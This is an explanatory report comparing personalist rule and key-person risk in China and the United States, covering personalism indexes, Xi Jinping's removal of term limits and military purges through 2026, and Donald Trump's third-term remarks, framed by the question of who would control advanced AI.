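# Personalist rule, leader succession and key-person risk in American and Chinese control of advanced AI

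## What is personalist rule, and what is key-person risk?

Under personalist rule, one leader, rather than a party, an army or a set of institutions, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Political scientists have studied it mostly in dictatorships such as Muammar Qaddafi's Libya and Idi Amin's Uganda. It now matters for advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work for which rulers now need skilled people, including government and military work. In practice, one officeholder may give the orders about how to use such AI, although people who argue over whether "America" or "China" should lead in it usually compare two political systems. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) describes China under Xi Jinping as a once collegial dictatorship that has moved towards personalism, and the United States under Donald Trump as a democracy where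 observers fear something similar. Personalism is a matter of degree, and judging how far either country has gone requires distinguishing the officeholder from the office.

### Regimes, leaders and successions

A regime is the lasting rules and institutions by which a country chooses leaders and makes decisions. In *New Data Set*, a catalogue of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, Geddes, Wright and Frantz focus on the rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy and the choice of leader. They include unwritten rules, since many dictatorships hide the real ones behind a democratic façade. In their example, the last Shah of Iran and his father ruled under one regime from 1925 to 1979. The clerics who overthrew the monarchy set up another, with a new elite and very different policies. When Ali Khamenei followed Ruhollah Khomeini as Supreme Leader,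 the rules stayed the same, so the regime continued. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime.

Succession, the passing of power from one leader to the next, can happen by rule, by struggle or by choice. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, quickly took over under the same rules. Leonid Brezhnev took power in the Soviet Union in 1964 by ousting Nikita Khrushchev. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad chose his elder son Basil and groomed him for the presidency. After Basil died in a car accident in 1994, Assad called home his younger son Bashar, an eye doctor training in London, and spent his last years removing Bashar's potential rivals.

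That car accident is also a fair example of key-person risk, the danger that an outcome depends on one individual's judgement, character or survival. The phrase comes from business, where investors worry about a firm that cannot manage without its founder. Political scientists seldom use it, though Frantz and colleagues describe much the same thing when they write that policy under Qaddafi, Amin and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic reflected the leader's whims. Personalist rule creates key-person risk in almost every area of government at once. But the risk can exist without personalist rule, wherever the law gives one person sole power over a particular decision. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, even if Congress, the courts and the party constrain the president on everything else.

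Elected leaders can loosen such checks through what Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls executive aggrandizement. The leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, and each change either passes some sort of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the body that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 64% of voters approved a new constitution in 2008 that the legislature could amend by a two-thirds majority. President Rafael Correa's party won such a majority, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

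Bermeo contrasts aggrandizement with the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Five executive coups took place in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Aggrandizement is slower and harder to oppose, because the leader can present every step as the voters' wish. But it need not end in personalist rule, since a disciplined party can strip the courts of their power and still be able to replace its own leader.

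### Why a ruler needs other people

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes, run ministries and guard the palace. The ruling coalition is the group whose active support a leader needs to stay in power. *The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) calls it the winning coalition, and compares organisations, from governments to football federations, by the size of this coalition and of the pool from which it is drawn. The book puts an American president's winning coalition at about 35 million voters. Estimates for Kim Jong-il's North Korea differed over whether it had seven or eight members.

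The number of supporters a leader needs affects how they govern. A leader who needs only seven people can cheaply give them private rewards, such as money or positions. Bribing millions is too expensive, so a leader who needs that many has to offer policies and public goods that they value. The size of the pool from which supporters are drawn also matters, because supporters who know they are easy to replace are more loyal for the same reward. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observe that he always paid his senior army officers.

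Geddes and colleagues agree that the coalition is central to understanding dictatorship, but they care less about its size than about whose interests it represents and whether its members can restrain the leader. This seems right. A coalition of ten generals with their own troops is the same size as one of ten courtiers whom the ruler can dismiss at will, but only the generals can stop him from doing something.

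Romania in December 1989 shows how quickly a ruler can fall without such people. Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the protesters. Within three days soldiers had arrested Ceauşescu, and after a summary trial they executed him and his wife. Usually, though, the coalition removes the ruler without a popular uprising. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers forced out 16.

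Svolik argues that some rulers escape the coalition's control despite these odds because no independent authority can hold a dictator to a bargain. If he takes more power than he agreed to, his allies can only try to overthrow him, and since the attempt may fail, they sometimes let a small power grab pass. Each successful grab weakens them, and after several they can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy while the threat still works to some extent, and an established autocracy once it no longer does. Historians draw a similar line between Stalin's rule before and after the purges, and between Mao's before and after 1958.

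Few dictators get that far. Those who do mostly leave office for reasons unconnected with their allies. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army drove out Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi. Committees with fixed members and regular meetings can slow the process down, because everyone who might object can see when a ruler breaks their rules. In a book published in 2012, the year Xi became party leader, Svolik gave the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee as an example of such a body and described leadership changes in China as regular and institutionalised.

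### Measuring personalism in dictatorships

Barbara Geddes first treated personalism as a type of regime. In a 1999 article she sorted dictatorships into rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified military could restrain the dictator. She wanted to test whether the types differed in how likely they were to break down. A later version of the classification added monarchies and some rarer forms, and allowed for hybrids.

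However, classifying regimes by type hides gradual change, because each regime got one label for its whole life. A party dictatorship that slowly turned into one-man rule was labelled either a party dictatorship throughout or personalist from the start. Svolik objected that the types overlap because they measure different things (who staffs the regime, and how much the leader can do alone). Researchers have since treated personalism as something that every dictatorship has to some degree, and that can rise or fall under the same leader. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright estimates personalism separately from party dominance and military rule, so a regime can have both a powerful party and a powerful individual.

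The index that Geddes, Wright and Frantz developed rests on eight yes-or-no judgements for each year of a dictator's rule. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divide them into a civilian and a military half. The civilian indicators are whether

- access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- the leader created a new support party after taking power;
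- the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- that committee is absent or merely a rubber stamp.

The military indicators are whether the leader

- personally controls the security apparatus;
- promotes loyal officers, or officers from his own group, or forces others to retire;
- creates a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or other new force loyal to himself;
- imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

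Adding up the yeses would give each indicator equal weight. The index uses an item response model instead, a method familiar from school testing, where some exam questions are harder than others and some separate strong from weak pupils better. The model assumes that each dictator has, in each year, a hidden level of personal power, θ. The probability that indicator k is present is then

P(k present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aₖθ − bₖ)))

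Here bₖ is the indicator's difficulty. The higher it is, the more personal power a ruler typically has before the indicator appears. The discrimination, aₖ, measures how sharply the indicator separates strong rulers from weak ones. The researchers estimate all of these values together from the whole data set, then rescale θ to run from 0 to 1.

Take an imaginary country in which a general seizes power. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all eight indicators have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, and that before looking at the evidence we expect θ to follow a standard bell curve. The most probable θ for each year, stretched so that no indicators give 0 and all eight give 1, then rises like this:

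| Year | What the general does | Indicators present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promotes loyal officers and hands ministries to personal followers | 2 | 0.29 |
| 7 | Founds a party to support him | 3 | 0.40 |
| 8 | Takes personal control of the police and intelligence services | 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Picks the party's executive committee, which stops refusing him anything | 6 | 0.71 |
| 12 | Sets up a presidential guard | 7 | 0.84 |
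| 14 | Jails rival officers without a fair trial | 8 | 1.00 |

In the real index the indicators differ in discrimination, so two rulers with four each can get different scores.

The order of events in the table is common. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced these steps for 466 dictators and found that most began quietly, with appointments. For 139 of them, the only opening move against the military was to promote loyalists, and 84% of those did it in their first year. Only seven opened with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. Another 28 gave civilian posts to loyalists and then founded a party, typically six years later. Their scores averaged 0.61 over their time in office, against about 0.37 for the whole sample. Long rule does not require these steps, since Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without making any of the eight moves.

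A leader who inherits a party and comes to dominate it doesn't meet the index's indicator for founding one, so a present-day head of the Chinese Communist Party, which dates from 1921, could meet at most seven of the eight indicators. The original data also stop in 2010, before Xi took power, so any score for him has to come from later coding.

Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, raises the deeper objection that the index tracks how much power the leader has taken from the elite, but not whether the elite's members can act together to use the power they still have. Kaire therefore scores an elite's capacity for collective action as power-sharing plus the product of power-sharing and cohesion. If both are measured from 0 to 1, an elite with power-sharing of 0.8 scores 1.52 when its cohesion is 0.9, but only 0.96 when its cohesion is 0.2. With power-sharing of 0.1, even perfect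 cohesion gives a score of only 0.2, which is roughly the position of North Korea's party officials.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party is Kaire's best case. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 let opposition parties and local authorities into the system. President Miguel de la Madrid later recalled that this kept increasing his own power, because the old guard saw that he had other options. The Geddes, Wright and Frantz index varies too little over those years to reflect this change. The index did better in Zimbabwe, where, like Kaire's measure, it showed Mugabe gradually losing power to his own party and army.

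Kaire also questions the assumption that an indicator means the same thing everywhere. A rubber-stamp committee may matter a great deal where the party is the only route to office and very little where the army runs the country. When meanings varied between regimes in simulated data, the standard model's estimates of the hidden trait had 20% more error than those of a model that allowed for the variation. The simulation does not show how much meanings vary among real dictatorships, but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between two countries' scores.

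### Why democracies need a different measure

Half of the eight indicators concern soldiers and police, and those indicators would hardly ever change in a democracy. Elected leaders rarely create private security forces, and most bargain over policy with their parties rather than with generals. Frantz and colleagues therefore built a separate index for democracies. It covers 1991 to 2020 and uses ten items that mostly concern the leader's relations with the party.

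Eight of the ten items describe the leader's career before winning office. Three of these record whether the leader created the party, whether the leader ever held office as an independent, and how many years the leader spent in an established party. The other five cover earlier posts, national or local, elected or appointed, including posts inside the party organisation. The remaining two items are expert ratings that can change later. One rates how far the party is a vehicle for one person's will, and the other rates how far the government portrays the leader as having extraordinary qualities. Party experience and party creation were the most informative items, with discriminations of about 2.5, compared with 0.75 for the expert rating of the party.

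The index relies on biography because Frantz and colleagues wanted to test whether personalist leaders go on to damage democracy, and they could not do that with a measure that already included the damage. They therefore left out how a leader treats courts, legislatures, the media and opposition parties. As a result, the index works better as a forecast on election day than as a record of what follows. If a president sidelined the courts in a second year in office, the score would stay the same unless one of the two expert ratings changed, so executive aggrandizement needs separate evidence. The two indexes also cannot place a Chinese leader and an American president on one scale, because one is based largely on what a ruler has done to the party and the army, and the other on what a politician did before taking office.

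## How did Xi Jinping come to rule without a term limit?

In March 2018, when Xi Jinping had led China for a little over five years, the legislature deleted the rule that limited the state president to two consecutive terms. The presidency is the weakest of his three posts, and the other two never had a written limit, so the amendment gave him few new powers. But it removed the only written rule that would have forced him to give up a post. Over the next five years he dropped the unwritten rules too. By October 2026, only one general remained with him on the commission that runs the armed forces.

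### Three posts, one written limit

As general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, Xi heads the organisation that chooses officials, sets policy and supervises the government. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, he commands the armed forces. The party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the same people normally sit on both. As state president, he hosts foreign leaders and signs laws that the legislature has passed. Deng Xiaoping dominated Chinese politics in the 1980s, though the military chairmanship was the only one of these three posts he ever held.

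The 1982 constitution limited the president, vice-president, premier and head of the legislature to two consecutive five-year terms, but set no such limit for the chairman of the military commission. The party's charter ruled out posts for life but set no term limit for the general secretary. On 11 March 2018 the legislature, the National People's Congress, voted by 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the limit for the president and vice-president. It kept the limit for the premier.

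Officials justified the change as a matter of consistency. They argued that one person should hold the top party, military and state posts, and that since the party and military posts had no term limit, the presidency should have none either. They said this would strengthen the party's unified leadership with Xi at its core. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, added that leaders would still retire and that nobody would hold office for life. The officials described the rules correctly, but extending the two-term limit to the party and military posts would have made the rules equally consistent.

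The limit mattered because each leader since the early 1990s had held all the top posts at once. A general secretary who stayed beyond ten years would have had to hand the presidency to someone else, in public and on a known date. The fixed date would have made a breach hard to miss, as regular committee meetings do in Svolik's account. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright recalled in a 2018 article for the political science site Good Authority that many analysts had expected Xi to step down in 2023 and then direct his successors from behind the scenes, as Deng had done. Once the limit was gone, officials who disliked Xi could no longer just wait for him to leave.

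### The norms built after Mao

Mao Zedong led the party until he died in 1976, at 82. His successors gradually developed practices to stop anyone from ruling that way again, though they wrote few of them down.

From 2002, China's Communist Party expected leaders to retire if they were 68 or older at a party congress, which meets every five years. Those aged 67 or younger could stay on or be promoted. *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress* (Guoguang Wu, 2025) describes similar rules far down the hierarchy. Provincial leaders and ministers could stay at 62 but retired in the next reshuffle at 63, and their deputies could stay at 57 but retired at 58. Officials could therefore work out years ahead when the people above them would leave.

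At the 2022 congress, Xi stayed in office at 69, as did Zhang Youxia, the top general, at 72, and Wang Yi, the top diplomat, at 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, had to retire, although the old rule would have let them stay. Lower down, nine members of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 senior officials from which the top leaders come, kept their seats at 63, while at least six born in the 1960s lost theirs. Wu concludes that Xi used the age limits selectively to keep and promote loyalists.

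Collective leadership faded more gradually. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, Xi's two predecessors, each member of the Politburo Standing Committee ran his own area of policy, and the general secretary had to bargain with them. The party named Xi its "core" in 2016. In 2017 it wrote his doctrine into its charter, along with the statement that the party leads everything, as China Brief's *Terminal Authority* recounts. In 2022 Xi replaced potential rivals in the leadership with loyalists.

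The party had also named heirs early. Hu joined the Standing Committee in 1992, ten years before he became general secretary. Xi joined it in 2007 and became a vice-chairman of the military commission in 2010, two years before he took over the party. Xi has put nobody in a similar position, at either the 2017 or the 2022 congress. In March 2023 the legislature elected him to a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

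These norms were less firm than they can seem. Jiang led the party for 13 years, retired from its leadership at 76, and kept the military chairmanship for almost two years after Hu succeeded him. Only Hu followed the norms completely, serving two full terms and then handing over the party and the army together. This helps explain why Xi met so little open resistance when he abandoned them. Below the top, though, the age rules had decided the careers of thousands of officials for two decades. Without those rules, promotion depended much more on Xi's favour.

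### The purges up to October 2026

Xi launched an anti-corruption campaign soon after taking power in 2012. By October 2026 the party had punished 7.9 million people, including more than 960 senior officials, according to party discipline commission figures cited in NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026).

*Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) compares two waves of purges in the armed forces. The first ran from 2012 to 2015 and mostly hit officers equivalent to American two-star generals, many of them in obscure regional posts. The second began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, and reached much higher ranks. By the end of 2025 it had brought down at least 18 officers in posts equivalent to four stars. On the eve of a party meeting in October 2025, the defence ministry announced the expulsion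 of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission. On 24 January 2026 it announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, whom Xi had kept on past retirement age, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

A database accompanying CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* lists 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022, including missing officers whose cases nobody has confirmed. The military leadership has about 176 posts at this level. Some posts changed hands more than once, so Taylor Fravel, one of the contributors, estimates that the purges have affected about 52% of the posts.

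The Central Committee held its fifth plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's English version of the official communique, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), lists 162 full members and 117 alternates, who can fill vacancies, as attending. Brookings' *Assessing China's fourth plenum* gives the figures for the previous year's meeting, which already had the lowest turnout since Mao's time.

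| | Full members | Alternates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected in October 2022 | 205 | 171 | 376 |
| Attended in October 2025 | 168 | 147 | 315 |
| Attended in October 2026 | 162 | 117 | 279 |

The combined total of full members and alternates is the best guide, because the party promotes alternates when full members lose their seats. More than a quarter of the people elected in 2022 were absent. NPR reports the same total and adds that many of the absentees are believed to be under investigation. *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (2026) counts 27 military members among the 37 full members who were absent in 2025.

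The 2026 meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, a figure that NPR also reports. The full Chinese text on the state broadcaster's website, 央视网's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), lists their names. The military commission had reported on 16 of them, including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and the party's discipline commission on the other 17. They were 24 full members and nine alternates of the Central Committee, according to Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026). One more alternate, the financial regulator Li Yunze, lost his party posts but not his membership. By comparison, the Central Committee that sat from 2012 to 2017, during Xi's first great purge, lost 38 members.

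The military commission had seven members in 2022. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli formally lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August 2026, which left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The plenum promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but the communique contains no new appointments to the commission. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) also describes him as the commission's only remaining general. He has spent his career on personnel and discipline and has no background in military operations.

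A commission this small is unusual but not quite new. John Culver, another contributor to the CSIS collection, points to the years after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, when the commission shrank from ten members to four and six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts. A camp led by the brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing was then fighting Deng's camp for control of the army, until both brothers lost their military positions in 1992. A purge on this scale can therefore happen during a real contest for power as well as under one man's unchallenged control.

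### Do the purges show strength or fear?

The party says the purges were necessary because corruption had become a danger to its survival. Outside observers disagree about what the purges show about Xi's position. In October 2025, Chatham House's *China’s leaders’ meeting confirms Xi’s authority* (2025) argued that the number of dismissals proved nobody could challenge him. The case for that view has since become stronger. A ruler who needs his generals usually keeps them happy, as Mugabe did. In July 2025, China Brief still described Xi as relying heavily on Zhang Youxia, a long-standing associate and the son of a revolutionary hero. Six months later Xi removed him, and nobody visibly resisted.

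China Brief also checked rumours that Xi was losing power. State media mentioned him as often as before, he kept a full schedule of meetings, and none of his main policies was reversed. Private bargaining might not affect any of these signs, but they are evidence against claims that rivals had already taken control.

Wu reads the purges as a sign of trouble that Xi made for himself. By October 2025 the party had confirmed the fall of 30 of the 376 people elected to the Central Committee in 2022, or 8%. At the same point in its term, the committee elected in 2012, which Xi had not chosen, had lost 4.8%. The rate was higher for the 2022 members even though Xi had closely supervised their selection and insisted that political reliability came first. The party had sent out 45 teams to assess candidates, and each team that went to a province interviewed more than 1,400 people on average.

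Wu attributes the purges to the end of the old norms. When Xi kept Zhang Youxia and Wang Yi past retirement age, he blocked promotion for the officers and diplomats below them, who could blame only him. Their rivals could then portray this resentment as disloyalty. As this account would predict, the armed forces and the foreign service were two of the main targets after 2022. The account is less useful for explaining why Zhang Youxia fell from power two months after Wu's article appeared, since he had gained more than almost anyone from the end of the retirement norm.

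Wuthnow tested four explanations against the careers of 43 officers who fell from power between 2023 and December 2025: a clean-up of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's wish to protect his power, and a general drive to make the army ready for war.

The start of the purge is consistent with a clean-up of one sector. Before June 2024, 13 of the 15 purged officers whose dates are known came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department. That month Xi told senior officers to widen the campaign, and 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere.

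Some evidence supports the factional account too, since 18 of the 43 had worked with He Weidong or in the same region. But only four had served in the army group that supposedly formed the core of his faction. Wuthnow also cites Daniel Mattingly's study of 12,000 military promotions, which found that ties to the commission's vice-chairmen mattered much less under Xi than before.

Wuthnow thinks self-protection may explain the case of Zhang Youxia, but not the cases of the many others who had no special link to Zhang and whom Xi himself had appointed. Wuthnow therefore favours readiness for war as the explanation. Of the 25 later cases, 16 involved operational commanders, who are responsible for preparing troops to fight.

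Career records are weak evidence of motive, however. Operational commanders are also the officers who could move troops against a ruler, so a leader who feared a coup might well dismiss the same people as one who was dissatisfied with their performance. Thomas Christensen, in the CSIS collection, regards the corruption charges as a distraction, because every officer near the top had paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If so, guilt cannot explain why some were dismissed and others stayed. He adds that Xi himself may not separate the two motives, since a general who fails to deliver what Xi wants may look disloyal to him.

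Xi could be both dominant and insecure. He has shown that he can remove almost anyone, which is good evidence of dominance. His reasons for removing people remain uncertain, but he keeps dismissing people he chose himself, which suggests that he cannot tell in advance who will be loyal or competent. This gives some support to the view that he acts out of insecurity. Svolik's theory leads us to expect dominance and insecurity together, because once colleagues can no longer threaten a ruler, they have every reason to flatter him, and he learns less about what they think.

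The purges probably make that problem worse. Christensen warns that if generals were purged for doubting that the army could meet Xi's targets, their successors will report only good news. Wuthnow judges that Xi can no longer get military advice through the commission. Both effects increase key-person risk because fewer people can now correct Xi's mistakes before he acts on them.

### What still limits Xi

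Xi depends on a party of about 100 million members to carry out his orders, and they often do it badly. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, quotes a speech in which Xi complained that officials ignored some directives or misapplied them, and that some professed loyalty while doing as they liked. China Brief describes officials who "lie flat", appearing to comply while doing as little as possible. Tighter discipline may encourage this. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that local officials may avoid any experiment that could attract an inspector.

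Some evidence, most of it older, suggests that Xi also bargained with the elite. When he reorganised the armed forces in 2015 and 2016, he left the army dominant over the other services and let the military go on investigating itself. Wuthnow sees this as a lasting limit on Xi, because civilian auditors still cannot examine the army's accounts. But many of the commanders whose support Xi may have needed then have since retired or fallen from power, and it is unclear whether anyone could now stop him from withdrawing the concession.

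Like any ruler in his seventies, Xi also has to delegate. Li Qiang, the premier, now travels abroad more than Xi does. Some of the central commissions that Xi chairs meet less often, and he sometimes sends them written instructions instead of attending. Delegating gives his deputies more influence over details but hardly constrains him, since he chose them and can dismiss them.

All these limits affect what Xi can get done, but hardly any affect whether he stays in office. A county official can spoil a policy by quietly ignoring a directive but cannot replace the leader. In Kaire's terms, party elites still hold much power in their own departments and provinces, but they probably lack cohesion because several years of purges have given them little reason to trust one another.

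### Measures of Xi's personal power

In a 2018 Good Authority article, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright assessed Xi against the personalism index for dictatorships. They gave him no numerical score but concluded that he was moving towards personalist dictatorship and had "not yet crossed the threshold". They found three indicators largely present: high office depended on personal loyalty to him, he controlled the security apparatus, and he controlled appointments to the party's executive committee. But they noted that, unlike Vladimir Putin with his National Guard, he had no armed force loyal to him alone. He had also risen through a strong existing party, where competence still counted towards promotion.

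That judgement is now eight years old and predates the third term and the second military purge. The article did not discuss whether the executive committee was a rubber stamp, whether Xi promoted loyal officers and forced out others, or whether he jailed officers without a fair trial. The purges since 2023 make the indicator on promotions and forced retirements easy to mark as present. The other two are harder to judge, because the Standing Committee meets in private and the military investigates its own officers in secret. Marking all three as present would raise Xi's total from three of the eight indicators to six. On the simplified scale used earlier for the imaginary general, that raises the score from 0.40 to 0.71. These are not real scores for Xi, but they illustrate how much depends on judgements about events that outsiders cannot see.

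Liu (2021), in *Pronoun Usage as a Measure of Power Personalization*, tried to avoid that difficulty by studying how leaders talk. Her theory is that leaders who feel constrained say "I" more, to claim credit for successes and specify which failures are theirs, while leaders who feel unconstrained say "we", as if they spoke for the whole people. She collected the major scheduled speeches of every chief executive of China, Singapore and Taiwan since independence, and calculated the ratio of "I" to "we". The ratio was higher where institutions constrained the leader. It also tended to fall before the usual measures showed a loss of constraints, so it might work as an early warning. She used speeches by four leaders from elsewhere, including Kim Il Sung of North Korea and Viktor Orbán of Hungary, to check that the pattern was not peculiar to Chinese.

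An outsider can count pronouns in speeches without knowing what happens in closed meetings, which is an advantage in studying China. But the pronoun ratio reflects how constrained a leader feels, which may differ from how constrained he is. Speechwriters or a change in party style could also shift it. The Chinese speeches in Liu's data end in 2016, two years before the legislature removed the term limit.

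## Could an American president rule personally or stay for a third term?

In the United States, different rules govern how long a president stays in office and how much he can do there, and the limits on how long he stays are much firmer. A president could gain great personal power and still leave after eight years, or could find a way to stay while Congress blocked everything he wanted. In China, Xi Jinping removed both his term limit and his potential rivals within a few years of each other. Donald Trump has no plausible lawful way to win a third election, but his control over the executive branch has grown a great deal since 2024, largely because the Supreme Court ruled that presidents had always been entitled to that control.

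### The limit of two elections

For most of American history, only custom kept presidents from serving more than two terms. George Washington stepped down after two, and nobody served longer until Franklin Roosevelt, who won four elections and died in 1945, a few months into his fourth term. Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment two years later. Legislatures in 41 states, across every region, ratified it, often with votes from both parties, according to *Presidential term limits and the 22nd Amendment*, an overview by the watchdog group CREW. The amendment took effect in February 1951.

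The Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice". A vice-president who takes over and serves more than two years of a predecessor's term can be elected only once, so ten years is normally the longest anyone can serve. Trump reached the limit by winning in 2016 and 2024, because it applies whether or not the terms are consecutive. China's old limit ruled out only a third consecutive term.

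Repealing the amendment would take another amendment. Two-thirds of each house of Congress, or a convention called by two-thirds of the state legislatures, would have to propose it, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, would have to ratify it. In January 2025 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, proposed allowing a third term for presidents whose first two were not consecutive, which would have helped Trump but not Barack Obama. Congress has not passed it, and doing so will soon require more Democratic votes. Democrats will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), so at least 21 of them would have to vote for repeal even if every Republican senator did.

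### The vice-presidential route

Because the amendment refers only to being elected, some lawyers have asked whether a two-term president could return to the office another way. *The Twice and Future President*, a 1999 law review article by Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant, argued that one could. Trump mentioned a version of the idea to NBC News in early 2025 (Weissert, 2026, *Trump still suggests he may seek a 3rd term*). In that version, Vice-President JD Vance would run for president in 2028 with Trump as his running mate, win, and step aside, so that Trump would become president without having won a third presidential election.

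The main legal obstacle is the Twelfth Amendment of 1804, which closes the vice-presidency to anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President". The meaning of "ineligible" is disputed. On the narrow reading, it refers only to the requirements that a president be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for fourteen years. Trump still meets these, and the Twenty-second Amendment bars him only from being elected president again. That amendment's drafting history gives the narrow reading some support, because an early House version would have barred two-term presidents from serving at all, and Congress settled on narrower wording.

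Those who reject the narrow reading reply that a person who may not be elected president is ineligible in the ordinary sense of the word. The Twelfth Amendment exists so that a vice-president can always take over, and it would make little sense to let voters choose one whom they could not choose as president. The states ratified the Twenty-Second Amendment soon after a president had won four times, and it is hard to believe that they acted to prevent a repeat while leaving a gap that any popular president could use with a friend's help. CREW holds that the amendment explicitly rules out a third Trump term, and three of its lawyers, Donald Sherman, Sacha Heymann and Debra Perlin, published a paper titled *The Ironclad Twenty-Second Amendment* in June 2026.

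No court has ruled on the question. The narrow reading fits the words well enough that a lawyer could argue it in good faith, but judges who adopted it would have to accept a result that almost nobody in 1951 could have wanted. Other routes, such as making Trump speaker of the House and having the president and vice president resign, raise the same dispute, because the succession law also requires that the speaker be eligible for the presidency.

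The plan also has a political weakness, because nobody could hold Vance to a promise to resign. Svolik argues that nobody can hold a dictator to a bargain, but here Trump would be the one unable to enforce it. Once sworn in, Vance would command the armed forces and could dismiss most senior officials, while Trump would hold an office with few powers of its own. Dmitry Medvedev handed the Russian presidency back to Vladimir Putin in 2012, but Putin had remained the stronger of the two throughout Medvedev's term. American voters would also know about the arrangement before they voted.

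### Trump's statements since March 2025

Trump told NBC News in March 2025 that "there are methods" for seeking a third term, and that running with Vance was only one of them. He later told *Time* magazine that there were loopholes but that he did not believe in using them. At times that year he seemed to drop the idea. At one cabinet meeting he said somebody else would be the Republican candidate in 2028, and named Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio as the likely choices. In October 2025 he said it was "pretty clear" that he was not allowed to run.

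Talk of a third term returned in the summer of 2026. In June, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said on television that "we're working on it" and that he expected to have "a couple of alternatives". Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) covers the next few weeks. On 22 July Trump opened a speech in Georgia by announcing his candidacy, then said he was kidding. Two days later, at a dinner for White House correspondents, he put on a "Trump 2028" cap and announced that he would run again. On 11 August a Roll Call reporter asked whether he was serious. "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong," Trump replied, but he did not answer when asked whether that meant no. On 15 August his social media account posted a picture of him in the cap with the words "We are going to win".

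In the same weeks he spoke as if he expected to leave. He told an audience on Long Island that their "next president" would take credit for his work, and he told reporters he would have only a few months to use the ballroom he is building at the White House, due to be finished late in 2028. In Michigan he hedged again, saying that in two and a half years "you may have a different president" and stressing the "may".

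Trump made his boldest claim on 22 October 2026, at a rally in Sioux City, Iowa, twelve days before the midterm elections. He told the crowd that the Democrats had cheated in 2020, that he had therefore won three times, and that "I think I have the right to run again" (von Lehe, 2026, *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*). Joe Biden won the 2020 election, so the premise is false. If it were true, Trump's legal position would be worse, because he would already have won one more election than the amendment allows. He partly retreated in the same speech, saying that he had studied the amendment for a loophole but that it was "quite concise" and left little "wiggle room".

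### Joke, bargaining or plan?

Some of Trump's aides and supporters describe the third-term talk as a joke at his opponents' expense. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Roll Call, "I think he's just messing with people," and added that the confusion draws attention away from the Iran war and allegations of corruption. The caps and punchlines fit the idea that he is joking better than his refusal to give a plain no when a reporter asked him directly.

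A second possibility is that Trump is protecting his bargaining power. Presidents usually lose influence in their last two years, because other politicians start to plan for whoever comes next. If ambitious Republicans think he might run, they have to delay their own campaigns and be careful about crossing him. A professor told Roll Call that Roosevelt's hedging in 1940 left other Democratic candidates "frozen". Xi gained a similar advantage when China removed his term limit in 2018. Trump revived the idea of a third term as the midterms approached, which supports this reading. But in the same August he also described how he would watch his successor on television, which a president trying to keep his party guessing would be unlikely to do.

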